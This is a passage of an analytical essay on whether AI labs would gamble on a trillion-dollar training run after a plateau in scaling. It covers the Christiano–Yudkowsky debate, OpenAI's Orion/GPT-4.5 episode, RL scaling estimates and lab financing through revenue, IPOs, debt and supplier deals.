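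Christiano reasoned that a slightly weaker system is usually worth nearly as much, so somebody will already have built and profited from it. In an earlier essay, he argued that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. He expected that by the time companies were investing trillions in AI, their revenues would also be in the trillions, although they would be investing mostly in the hope of future profit.

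Christiano treated nuclear weapons as the most extreme case he found plausible, one where somebody can "spend $100B for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. A $1 trillion run would cost ten times as much. He also said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

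Yudkowsky thought a technology could be 95% complete and still have much less than 10% of its eventual impact. He said a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations was almost worthless economically. In a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, and grows if it is 1.001 times as large. If AI works like this, poor returns just below a threshold are weak evidence of what the returns would be above it.

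This supports the $1 trillion gamble less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky didn't expect labs to find the threshold by spending blindly. He imagined an exciting result that persuades a board to put $100 million into scaling, or an odd prototype away from where most of the industry's money was going. He doubted that even a quadrillion dollars could scale GPT-3 into an AI capable of runaway self-improvement. On his view, a lab stuck on a plateau might be close to a breakthrough but would probably need a new idea to get there.

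Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the debate, largely agreed with Christiano about sudden jumps. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he cites data collected by the research group AI Impacts, in which nuclear weapons are an extreme outlier. The country that built them also had the most money to spend and could afford many bets. He adds that over the previous decade the AI field had failed to build models as large as it could afford. If labs were that cautious when scaling was still cheap and producing results, we shouldn't expect them to be bolder at $10 billion without results.

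AI revenue has since grown much faster than Christiano guessed. He suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, might start at under $10 million a year and double annually, reaching about $300 million by 2026. Anthropic alone took in about a hundred times that from all its products in the first nine months of 2026. Still, revenue rose alongside spending, roughly as he expected, instead of appearing all at once after a long period of unprofitable spending. Models were improving throughout, so this doesn't show how investors would behave if progress plateaued.

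### A jump after success

Nesov estimated what training systems cost in reply to a scenario that someone posted on a forum in 2025. In the scenario, a company spends $10 billion and gets an AI with fully human-level abilities. Delighted, the company repeats the same training with $1 trillion, perhaps borrowed, and creates a superintelligence that kills everyone.

If a $10 billion run produced human-level AI, a lab seeking $1 trillion for the next stage of scaling would have huge revenue, a working system to show lenders, and good evidence that more compute was still producing more ability. A lab whose smaller runs had plateaued would be seeking the same $1 trillion without any of these.

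The person who posted the scenario somewhat doubted it, because such a jump would contradict the labs' stated plans and past behaviour. But they pointed out that profits could rise quickly once AI was good enough to replace workers, which might justify an expansion that hadn't made sense before. Nesov answered that nobody could scale up a hundredfold in a few months. Buildings and cooling take about nine months and installing the chips another two or three, and the world's supply of AI chips was less than a hundred times what one training system used. He thought a lab was more likely to find a way to use existing chips together across different locations. Another commenter expected labs to get further by improving their algorithms on the hardware they already had.

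According to a comment under *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, the feasibility of scaling beyond $10–50 billion depends on whether reasonably priced systems keep getting sufficiently more useful. By that standard, a larger run might be feasible in the forum scenario, but would not be if usefulness had plateaued.

### Who collects the prize?

The example assumes that the lab itself would earn the made-up $10 trillion prize, which is a much stronger assumption than that the capability would be worth $10 trillion to the world. As Yudkowsky noted in 2021, companies with competitors may earn much less than the value they create. If the capability were worth $10 trillion in total and the lab kept half, the lab would still buy the first two runs, though the second would barely be worth it. If it kept a tenth, the $32 billion run would have an expected value of $25 billion,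 and the lab wouldn't buy any of the runs.

This helps explain why the optimal investment in an economic model can be far more than any company would consider. Epoch AI reports that the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion according to GATE, a result Epoch calls dubious. *GATE* calculates what a planner would invest to maximize consumption across the whole economy, so it counts gains that would go to customers, rivals and everyone else. The planner invests less under an option that makes it overlook some of the wider benefits of research.

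The lab might also leave harms to other people out of its calculation. In the forum scenario, the $1 trillion run could look like an excellent investment to a company that considered only its own revenue, but a full calculation would have to include the chance that everyone dies.

### Waiting for a cheaper run

A lab that decides against a run today can still do it later for less money. At the rates used earlier, cheaper chips and better algorithms cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 4.2 each year. The $316 billion run costs more than its expected value of $263 billion today, but after one year it would cost about $75 billion and be worth the money.

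The $1 trillion run would cost about $240 billion after one year, $57 billion after two and less than $14 billion after three. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the lab's expected loss would be $730 billion if it bought the run now, after the first three had failed, compared with an expected profit of about $190 billion in today's money if it waited three years.

As before, this assumes that algorithms keep improving on a flat budget and that these improvements also lower the threshold. If only chips got cheaper, the lab would have to wait nearly four years for the cost to fall below $270 billion, which is still a strong reason to wait. Epoch AI estimates that the same logic limits a single run to about nine months.

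Nuclear weapons also became more cost-effective. Christiano thought spending a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars beyond the Manhattan Project would have produced significantly more destruction or deterrence per dollar. Shulman dates the big gains in military power per dollar to the hydrogen bomb and the decade after it.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* notes that waiting keeps a company flexible but doesn't build its internal capability. A lab could address this by continuing its research and smaller runs while it waited. Its main reason to hurry would be the fear that a rival might reach the threshold first.

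### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Expected value can justify almost any run if the imagined prize is big enough. A 0.1% chance of winning $1 quadrillion is worth $1 trillion. If critics put the chance at 0.01%, an enthusiast can imagine a prize ten times larger, and nobody can measure which probability is right.

One answer is that the prize is limited. A quadrillion dollars is more than eight years of world output, and a lab can't collect more than its customers have. Enthusiasts can reply that advanced AI would make the economy much larger. Arguments like I.J. Good's about runaway growth may show that this is possible, but they give no reason to think the next run is more likely to produce such an AI.

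A better answer is that the same reasoning also supports cheaper gambles. If new training methods cost $1 billion each to test, and each has the same 0.1% chance of reaching the same prize, the lab could try a thousand of them for the price of one $1 trillion run. Even someone who accepts that the prize is enormous should want to try those first.

Expected value is also an average over many tries, and a lab could probably afford a $1 trillion run only once. In the original example, the direct jump breaks even on average but loses the entire trillion nine times out of ten. By contrast, the United States could have carried on with the war if the Manhattan Project had failed to produce an atomic bomb, since Christiano estimates that the project took only a couple of per cent of total munitions spending.

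## What have labs done when a larger run disappointed?

The closest real case to a plateau at $10 billion is a much smaller run in 2024, when OpenAI trained a model called Orion with about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. By most accounts, the model improved less than OpenAI had hoped. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The company then spent more on research, but probably trained its next flagship, GPT-5, with less compute than GPT-4.5.

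### What people said about Orion

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was changing its strategy because its models were improving more slowly. According to passages quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that Orion, the next flagship model, would probably be significantly better than the previous one. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it was better, but the improvement was far smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The Obsolete Newsletter's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* adds that one employee said Orion was stronger at language tasks but perhaps no better at programming.

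Bloomberg, citing its own sources in a story that NDTV ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, reported that OpenAI finished a model's first round of training in September and that the model fell short of what the company wanted. Two people blamed its weakness at programming partly on a shortage of code to train on. Three people said that a coming version of Google's Gemini was also missing internal expectations, and one said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older Opus, but by less than a model of its size and cost should have. Google said it was pleased with its progress. Reuters' *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) cited three more unnamed sources on delays and disappointing results at major labs.

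The three outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their stories may not be fully independent. But the stories are consistent with the public record. Anthropic removed the statement that 3.5 Opus was "coming soon" from its website, a change a spokesperson called a marketing decision, and OpenAI did not release Orion until the following year.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and early champion of scaling, told Hu and Tong on the record that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He gave no figures and didn't specify which results he meant. He had left OpenAI earlier that year to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which was working on an alternative. As The Obsolete Newsletter points out, SSI had far less money than its rivals, so he stood to benefit if money mattered less. Executives at the larger labs had the opposite incentive, because their investors were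 paying for continued improvement. Even so, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on a podcast that month that he would bet on the scaling laws continuing but wasn't certain they would.

At a conference in October 2024, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the company's first reasoning model, o1, asked whether anyone was really going to train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down," he said. He was promoting a cheaper alternative at the time, but his employer was also the company most likely to attempt such a run.

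### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls GPT‑4.5 the company's largest model and lists its scores beside those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's everyday model, and o3-mini, a small model trained with RL to reason before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
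| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so its scores hadn't plateaued. It answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But a small model with better later training beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics, science and fixing bugs.

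OpenAI's testers modestly preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, choosing its answers between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question (50% would mean no preference). Customers had to pay 15 to 30 times GPT-4o's price, according to *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025). OpenAI warned at the launch that it might not keep selling the model to developers, because it needed the computing capacity to build future models. Altman called GPT-4.5 "giant" and "expensive", and Quartz quotes him saying that the company was out of GPUs, the chips that train and run these models.

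OpenAI initially wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". Kahn reports that the company deleted the line within hours without explanation. Two former employees told him that OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5 and changed the name when the model didn't improve as much as expected. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave a different account to Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*. He said the name matched the prediction from earlier models for that amount of compute. Asked whether returns had started to tail off, he answered, "No, we are seeing the same returns."

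These accounts can be reconciled. Gwern had pointed out that a tenfold increase is much smaller than the usual step between GPT models. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff later said on a podcast that each whole version number stood for a hundredfold increase. OpenAI could have hoped for a model good enough to call GPT-5 and got about the improvement it should have expected from a tenfold increase.

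An outside analysis partly supports Chen. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because they came out close together, differences between them should mostly reflect scale. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to the Llama models' benchmark scores and found that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 at least as much as ten times the compute would predict. But OpenAI also had about two years between the two models to improve its methods. If better methods account for part of the gain, the extra compute contributed less than this comparison suggests.

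The podcast notes also help explain why a lab might lose interest in a run that had gone to plan. The staff said the loss fell predictably, and they checked it on OpenAI's unpublished code, which the model couldn't have memorized. They described the improvement as more common sense and a better feel for nuance, which are hard to measure and to charge for. They also said that, for some kinds of data, supply limited GPT-4.5 more than compute did, whereas compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4.

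### Two other very large models

There is less evidence on Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. According to a note in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly outperform the best rival models on benchmarks. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. Transformer reported that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of CSET told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

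Comparisons between companies can't isolate the effect of training run size, since Meta and xAI may have had worse methods than their rivals. But they do show that by 2025 the largest run no longer guaranteed the best model. Epoch says that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If compute had grown fivefold a year, as it did for the very largest runs, it would have increased about 56-fold over that period.

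### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It hasn't published the model's training compute, but Epoch AI thinks the final run very likely used less than GPT-4.5's. Epoch's explanation depends on the difference between pretraining and post-training, the later stages of training, including RL.

Until 2024, labs typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch illustrates this with round numbers of $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it, though it thinks the real total was a little under $500 million. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. On Epoch's round numbers, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling pretraining.

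Epoch also estimates that the new methods let a lab match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, which would cut the $202 million bill to $22 million. The saving depends on the benchmark, and Epoch had little data to estimate it from, but even a threefold saving would have given OpenAI a strong reason to switch.

OpenAI could have sought both benefits by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch it had neither the time nor the compute for the necessary experiments. In RL, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt takes more compute with a larger model. OpenAI also needed well-designed practice tasks, which take time to make. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that he believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5's weakness in that area as "a big disaster".

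Chips were scarce too. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Continuing the pattern of the GPT series would have meant about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, which he thinks would have used around half of the company's chips for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. The decision to train a smaller model therefore doesn't show how OpenAI would have reacted to the same disappointing result if it had had spare chips and no rival close behind.

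### Where the effort went

RL was cheap because labs had hardly used it on this scale. Inference saved money in a different way, because a smaller model can spend extra compute only on the questions that need it, while a larger model costs more on every question. If 1% of questions need 30 times as much compute and the rest need no more than before, the total cost of inference rises by 29%. Getting the same improvement from a model that costs ten times as much to run would multiply the total cost by ten.

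Brown gave the most extreme example, saying that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. That factor is unlikely to carry over to most work, because poker has fixed rules and a program can search through possible continuations. Extra thinking also costs money every time the model is used. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, OpenAI charged six times as much per token for o1-preview as for GPT-4o. But a lab could offer extra thinking without first raising the money for a larger run.

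Small experiments can also produce ideas that make larger runs more valuable. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current period of AI research, ran on two GPUs. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after researchers tested it at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed, but thought SSI's $3 billion was enough to prove an idea, since much of its rivals' larger budgets went to inference and product work.

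If an experiment leads to a better method, the lab can use it in every later model. A larger run may produce one better model, but it makes the next run more efficient only if the researchers learn something from it. The staff who trained GPT-4.5 expected to keep finding small gains in how much a model learns from its data, "10% here, 20% there". Seven gains of 10% would nearly double that amount. Algorithmic progress is especially attractive when text is scarce, because buying more GPUs doesn't produce more text.

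### How far can RL go?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who studies AI scaling, argued in October 2025 that the savings from reinforcement learning (RL) wouldn't last. He estimated that RL would need a million times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute in pretraining.

He started with two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. This was consistent with a later chart, in which 10,000 times as much RL compute, across o1 and its successor o3, raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

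Ord then compared inference with pretraining, using earlier estimates which suggest that 1,000 times more inference gives about the same improvement as 100 times more pretraining. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the same improvement would take 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, times more RL.

Those early gains still took little extra compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL between o1 and o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggests the company had already reached that point.

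Suppose a lab plateaus after spending $5 billion on pretraining and $5 billion on RL, then spends another $990 billion on RL alone. Its RL compute rises about 200-fold. Ord estimates that a given gain takes three times as many orders of magnitude of RL compute as of pretraining compute, so the benefit would equal that of raising pretraining compute by the cube root of 200, or just under sixfold. If the lab had enough data, it could get that much pretraining for about $25 billion more at constant prices.

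The evidence for Ord's figure is limited. It comes mostly from OpenAI's charts of one kind of test, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. A percentage score also flattens as it approaches 100%, so the slope depends on which part of the curve a chart shows. The exchange rate between inference and pretraining is a rough average, and any error in it would carry over into Ord's figure.

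Critics also doubt that early RL methods are a good guide to later ones. They cite Khatri and colleagues, who found that simple methods reached a ceiling but a more careful combination of techniques improved predictably with compute. Other experiments suggest that larger models learn more efficiently from RL. If so, a lab would gain most by increasing model size and RL together, and a calculation that treats them separately would understate the gain. Ord himself notes that RL has enabled game-playing systems to surpass anything in human examples.

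These objections make the factor of a million very uncertain. They give less reason to spend $1 trillion on RL as labs now do it, because a better method would first have to work in smaller runs. If it did, a lab might get past the plateau with runs of about $10 billion.

### More compute, smaller runs

OpenAI's research budget grew while the final training run for its flagship model shrank. Using press reports of the company's spending and projections, Epoch AI estimates its R&D compute spending at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024, when about a tenth went to final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that OpenAI used more compute for experiments in 2024 than for final training runs and inference combined.

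If GPT-5's final run cost less than $500 million, it took under 6% of OpenAI's projected $9 billion research budget for 2025. OpenAI may have done other final runs that year, so this may not be the share for all of them. But the company could have made its flagship run ten times larger within that budget by cutting much of its other research, and it chose to keep the experiments instead.

The new buildings and chips that labs announce are poor evidence of how large their next run will be, because a company can also use them to answer customers' questions, do RL training and run thousands of small experiments. In 2024 Sonya Huang, an investor at Sequoia, told Hu and Tong that she expected a move away from huge pretraining clusters towards networks of servers for inference. Nvidia could still sell plenty of chips during such a move, although Hu and Tong expected it to face more competition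 in inference than in training.

A forecast of training run size based on total compute spending could miss a plateau entirely. The lab's spending would keep rising, and its newest models might keep improving, while its largest run stayed the same size for years. The equipment would also remain available if someone found a reason for a larger run.

### The return of larger models

Epoch expected the smaller runs to be temporary. It cites an estimate that labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months. Tripling post-training would then double total training compute, whereas tripling it at the start would have added only 2%. In September 2025 Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. According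 to Transformer, OpenAI's former chief research officer Bob McGrew made the same argument when he wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, may have been the first successful large models after the pause. Neither company has published its model's training compute. An informal outside estimate puts both at around 10 to 25 times the original GPT-4's pretraining compute, similar to GPT-4.5 or somewhat above it. The same source supposes that both also received far more RL than GPT-4.5. Sutskever told Patel that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, but he was relying on Twitter posts.

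Better hardware for inference might explain the timing. Nesov, whose cost estimates appear earlier, calculates that a standard server for large models had about 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, while the racks that Nvidia began delivering in 2025 have 13.7. A model with several trillion parameters has to be split across several of the older servers but can fit in one of the new racks. If GPT-4.5 was that large, as outside experts believe, it struggled commercially partly because OpenAI released it before there were enough of the new racks to run it cheaply.

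Even less is known about Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most prominent models of 2026, because the companies are secretive. Price is a weak clue to a model's size. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, while Astra costs $10 and $50. Astra could be smaller than GPT-4.5, or it could be larger but run on much more efficient hardware. In late 2025, You expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Even a run of that size would use only about a fiftieth of the compute that $10 billion would buy at the prices Nesov expects in 2028. Some labs paused training in 2026 for safety reasons, so the pauses don't show that larger runs had stopped yielding worthwhile gains.

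### Was there an overall plateau?

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. By this measure, the best models kept improving at a steady rate after Orion disappointed its developers.

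The index doesn't show why they improved. A model can score higher because it is larger, has had more RL, was trained on better data, or spends longer thinking about each question. The index combines only benchmark scores, so a 16-point gain from better methods looks the same as one from a larger run. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would need several models of different sizes trained with the same methods, as in the Llama 3 comparison. The leading labs don't publish enough about their models for outsiders to do this.

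Indirect evidence suggests that scale wasn't the only cause. Epoch found that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Much of that faster growth came while most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Better methods and longer thinking must explain much of it, although the labs' experiments to develop those improvements also took compute. Steady progress on the index is therefore compatible with a plateau in the gains from larger pretraining runs. It is also compatible with Ord being right about RL, if other improvements made up the difference.

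### From a tenfold step to a hundredfold one

GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and cost less than $500 million. OpenAI could treat it as an experiment and move on, because its final run used only about a tenth of one year's research compute. The hypothetical plateau begins with runs at least 20 times as expensive. No lab could absorb the loss of a $1 trillion run in the same way, because it would cost at least 2,000 times as much as GPT-4.5.

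GPT-4.5 also brought more improvement than a run on a plateau would. It scored higher than GPT-4o, and its loss apparently fell as predicted. Scaling still worked, but OpenAI turned to other methods because they brought more improvement per dollar. A lab whose $10 billion runs had brought no clear gain would have a stronger reason to switch.

But OpenAI had unusually good alternatives. It could expand RL, which cost about 1% as much as pretraining, and having models think longer had only just become a practical way to improve answers. By the time runs cost $10 billion, labs will probably have spent heavily on both methods. If those had stopped helping too, a lab couldn't repeat what OpenAI did in 2025. It would have to look for a new method, wait for cheaper compute or risk a larger run, and the Orion episode gives no direct evidence of which it would choose.

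The episode suggests that a lab might give up on larger models only temporarily. If the outside estimates are right, Google and Anthropic were selling models of about GPT-4.5's size or larger within a year of its release, after better RL and new hardware had made them worthwhile. A lab spending $10 billion on a run might similarly stay at that size for a few years and then resume scaling. By then, 100 times the compute would cost much less than $1 trillion.

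In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said he thought a hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, though "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). His company is built on that view, so he isn't neutral. His explanation of why companies had liked pretraining is more useful here. He said it was a low-risk way to invest, because they knew that more data and compute would get them something, whereas research might produce nothing. After a plateau, a lab's managers could no longer count on a larger run getting them something when they asked for the money.

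## Who could pay for a trillion-dollar run, and on what conditions?

After a plateau, a lab could draw on its own revenue, a large technology company, shareholders, lenders, suppliers or governments. A well-run lab could already cover the computing time for a $10 billion run from most of these sources. For a $1 trillion run, it would need backers to provide far more than any of them has put into an AI lab so far, and they would want different things in return.

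Anthropic is the best case to study because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The accounts are in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before such a sale, and in later amendments.

### A lab's own revenue

Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion from a month earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. At that rate, a $10 billion run would cost about six weeks of revenue, and a $1 trillion run would cost more than 12 years of revenue.

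Anthropic's revenue roughly pays for the research it does now and leaves nothing for a much larger run. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports operating expenses of $34.5 billion for the first nine months of the year, slightly more than revenue, including $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. It lost $567 million in the third, mainly because it rented $5 billion of compute on expensive short-term contracts and booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme.

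If progress plateaued and a lab gave up on larger runs, it would probably have the most spare money soon afterward, and then less and less. About two-thirds of Anthropic's compute goes to training, research and internal use, so a lab could cut that bill and keep far more of its revenue. But its customers might leave for open models, which anyone can download. These are only about four months behind closed models, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so they could catch up within months if the leading models stopped improving. They also tend to be cheaper. Moonshot, a Chinese company, already offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

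How labs earn revenue also makes it hard to put everything into one run. Anthropic said in a draft of its prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A company in that position can't easily commit most of its compute to one run for nine months and release nothing in the meantime.

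### Large technology companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. Much of that serves cloud customers and has little to do with training. At that rate, the four companies would need about 20 years to buy the $15 trillion of equipment that a $1 trillion run requires at Nesov's ratio, even if they spent the money on nothing else. The $150 billion system for a $10 billion run would cost about a fifth of one year's spending.

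These companies paid for the first phase of their AI expansion from free cash flow, the cash left over from their ordinary business. They have lately turned to borrowing and selling shares, according to The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026). Google, for example, announced plans to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Their investors are also getting nervous. In late October, investors sold technology shares after disappointing results from Amazon, Intel and Alphabet, even though AI models were still improving.

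Large technology companies are the private backers most able to take the risk, because those that also sell advertising or cloud services could survive a failed run that would bankrupt a lab. But they could also rent the same chips to thousands of customers, so they would need to expect a giant run to earn more than that rent. If models plateaued while businesses were still finding new uses for the existing ones, renting would look much better.

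### Shareholders

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale ever, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would buy about 8% of the computing time for a $1 trillion run. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer. Those orders come to about $550 billion, little more than half of the $1 trillion, and they overstate the real demand because investors who expect to get only part of an order tend to ask for more than they want.

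Anthropic has the money for a $10 billion run. It gets about $79.4 billion of the proceeds from its IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and its founders get the rest. Some of its suppliers agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Anthropic also held $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which brings the total to about $237 billion, before fees and any spending since then. That is more than the $150 billion system costs, though Anthropic has promised much of the money to its compute suppliers.

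Shareholders want growth in return, and they react quickly when it slows. Some investors valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion in August 2026, then at $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. Its revenue growth had slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, though growth of 45% a quarter still multiplies revenue more than fourfold in a year. The market value was back at around $2 trillion after the first day of trading, so investor confidence can also recover quickly. But a plateau in revenue would disappoint investors far more than the slowdown that cut the valuation by $500 billion.

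If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, selling $1 trillion of new shares would give the buyers a third of the company. If its value had fallen to $1 trillion, they would get half. To raise $15 trillion at a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic would have to give buyers 88% of the company, and the attempt would almost certainly push down the share price.

Shareholders couldn't necessarily stop a lab from spending money it already had on a run. Anthropic's seven founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects the majority of the board. By law, the company must also balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public benefit. Founders who believed in a threshold could therefore spend a few hundred billion dollars against the wishes of most investors. They would still need those investors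 to agree to buy new shares to raise the next trillion.

OpenAI has less access to public-market money for now, since observers don't expect it to list before 2027. Yeni Şafak reports that Sam Altman called going public this year "ill-advised" and that the company first wants to see how the market receives Anthropic.

### Lenders

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt, which it would repay only after its other debts, trades at a yield of around 8.5%. At 8.5%, interest on $1 trillion would be $85 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized October revenue. The company's actual debt at the end of September was $6.2 billion, in notes held by Amazon that can convert into shares.

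Lenders would charge an even higher interest rate for a gamble on a threshold, because they don't share in the prize. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a run has a 10% chance of success, and that the borrower can repay nothing if it fails. To break even on average, the lender would have to get back ten times the loan when the run succeeds. The lender would then in effect own most of the prize, as shareholders do.

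A lab could borrow more cheaply by offering security, such as its existing revenue or the equipment itself, but both would be worth less after a plateau. AI chips last only about three years, and if several labs cut back at once, they would all try to sell or rent out the same kinds of chips. Debt is a poor way to pay for a $1 trillion run that nobody outside the lab has asked for, though it works well for a data centre that already has customers under contract.

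### Chip makers and cloud partners

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC bought the shares in the $26 billion private sale, with Nvidia taking $10 billion. All seven supply things Anthropic needs, and the shares they bought carry no votes. Amazon's support is tied even more closely to its own sales. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points to a credit facility in Amazon's quarterly report that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute to Anthropic. The facility expires 30 months after the listing, which would be about May 2029.

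Suppliers might keep funding a lab after shareholders had stopped, because suppliers profit from selling it chips whether or not the run works. Suppose a chip maker earns 50 cents of profit on each dollar of chips, and the lab would not buy them without help. The chip maker could put those 50 cents into the lab's shares, lose all of it, and be no worse off than if it had never made the sale. On these invented numbers, suppliers could rationally fund up to half the cost of the chips. Someone else would have to pay for the other half, plus the buildings and power.

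That help might disappear when labs need it most, because the suppliers' own share prices depend on demand for AI. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply it, and resell its products. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI turns out less profitable than people expect: share prices fall, debts become harder to repay, and the revenue that companies have promised each other never arrives. A plateau that convinced investors AI had stopped improving could cause all of this at once.

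### Contracts signed before anyone knows the results

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months of September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic might have to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

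Some of the largest deals are these, as Mowshowitz and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) report them:

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
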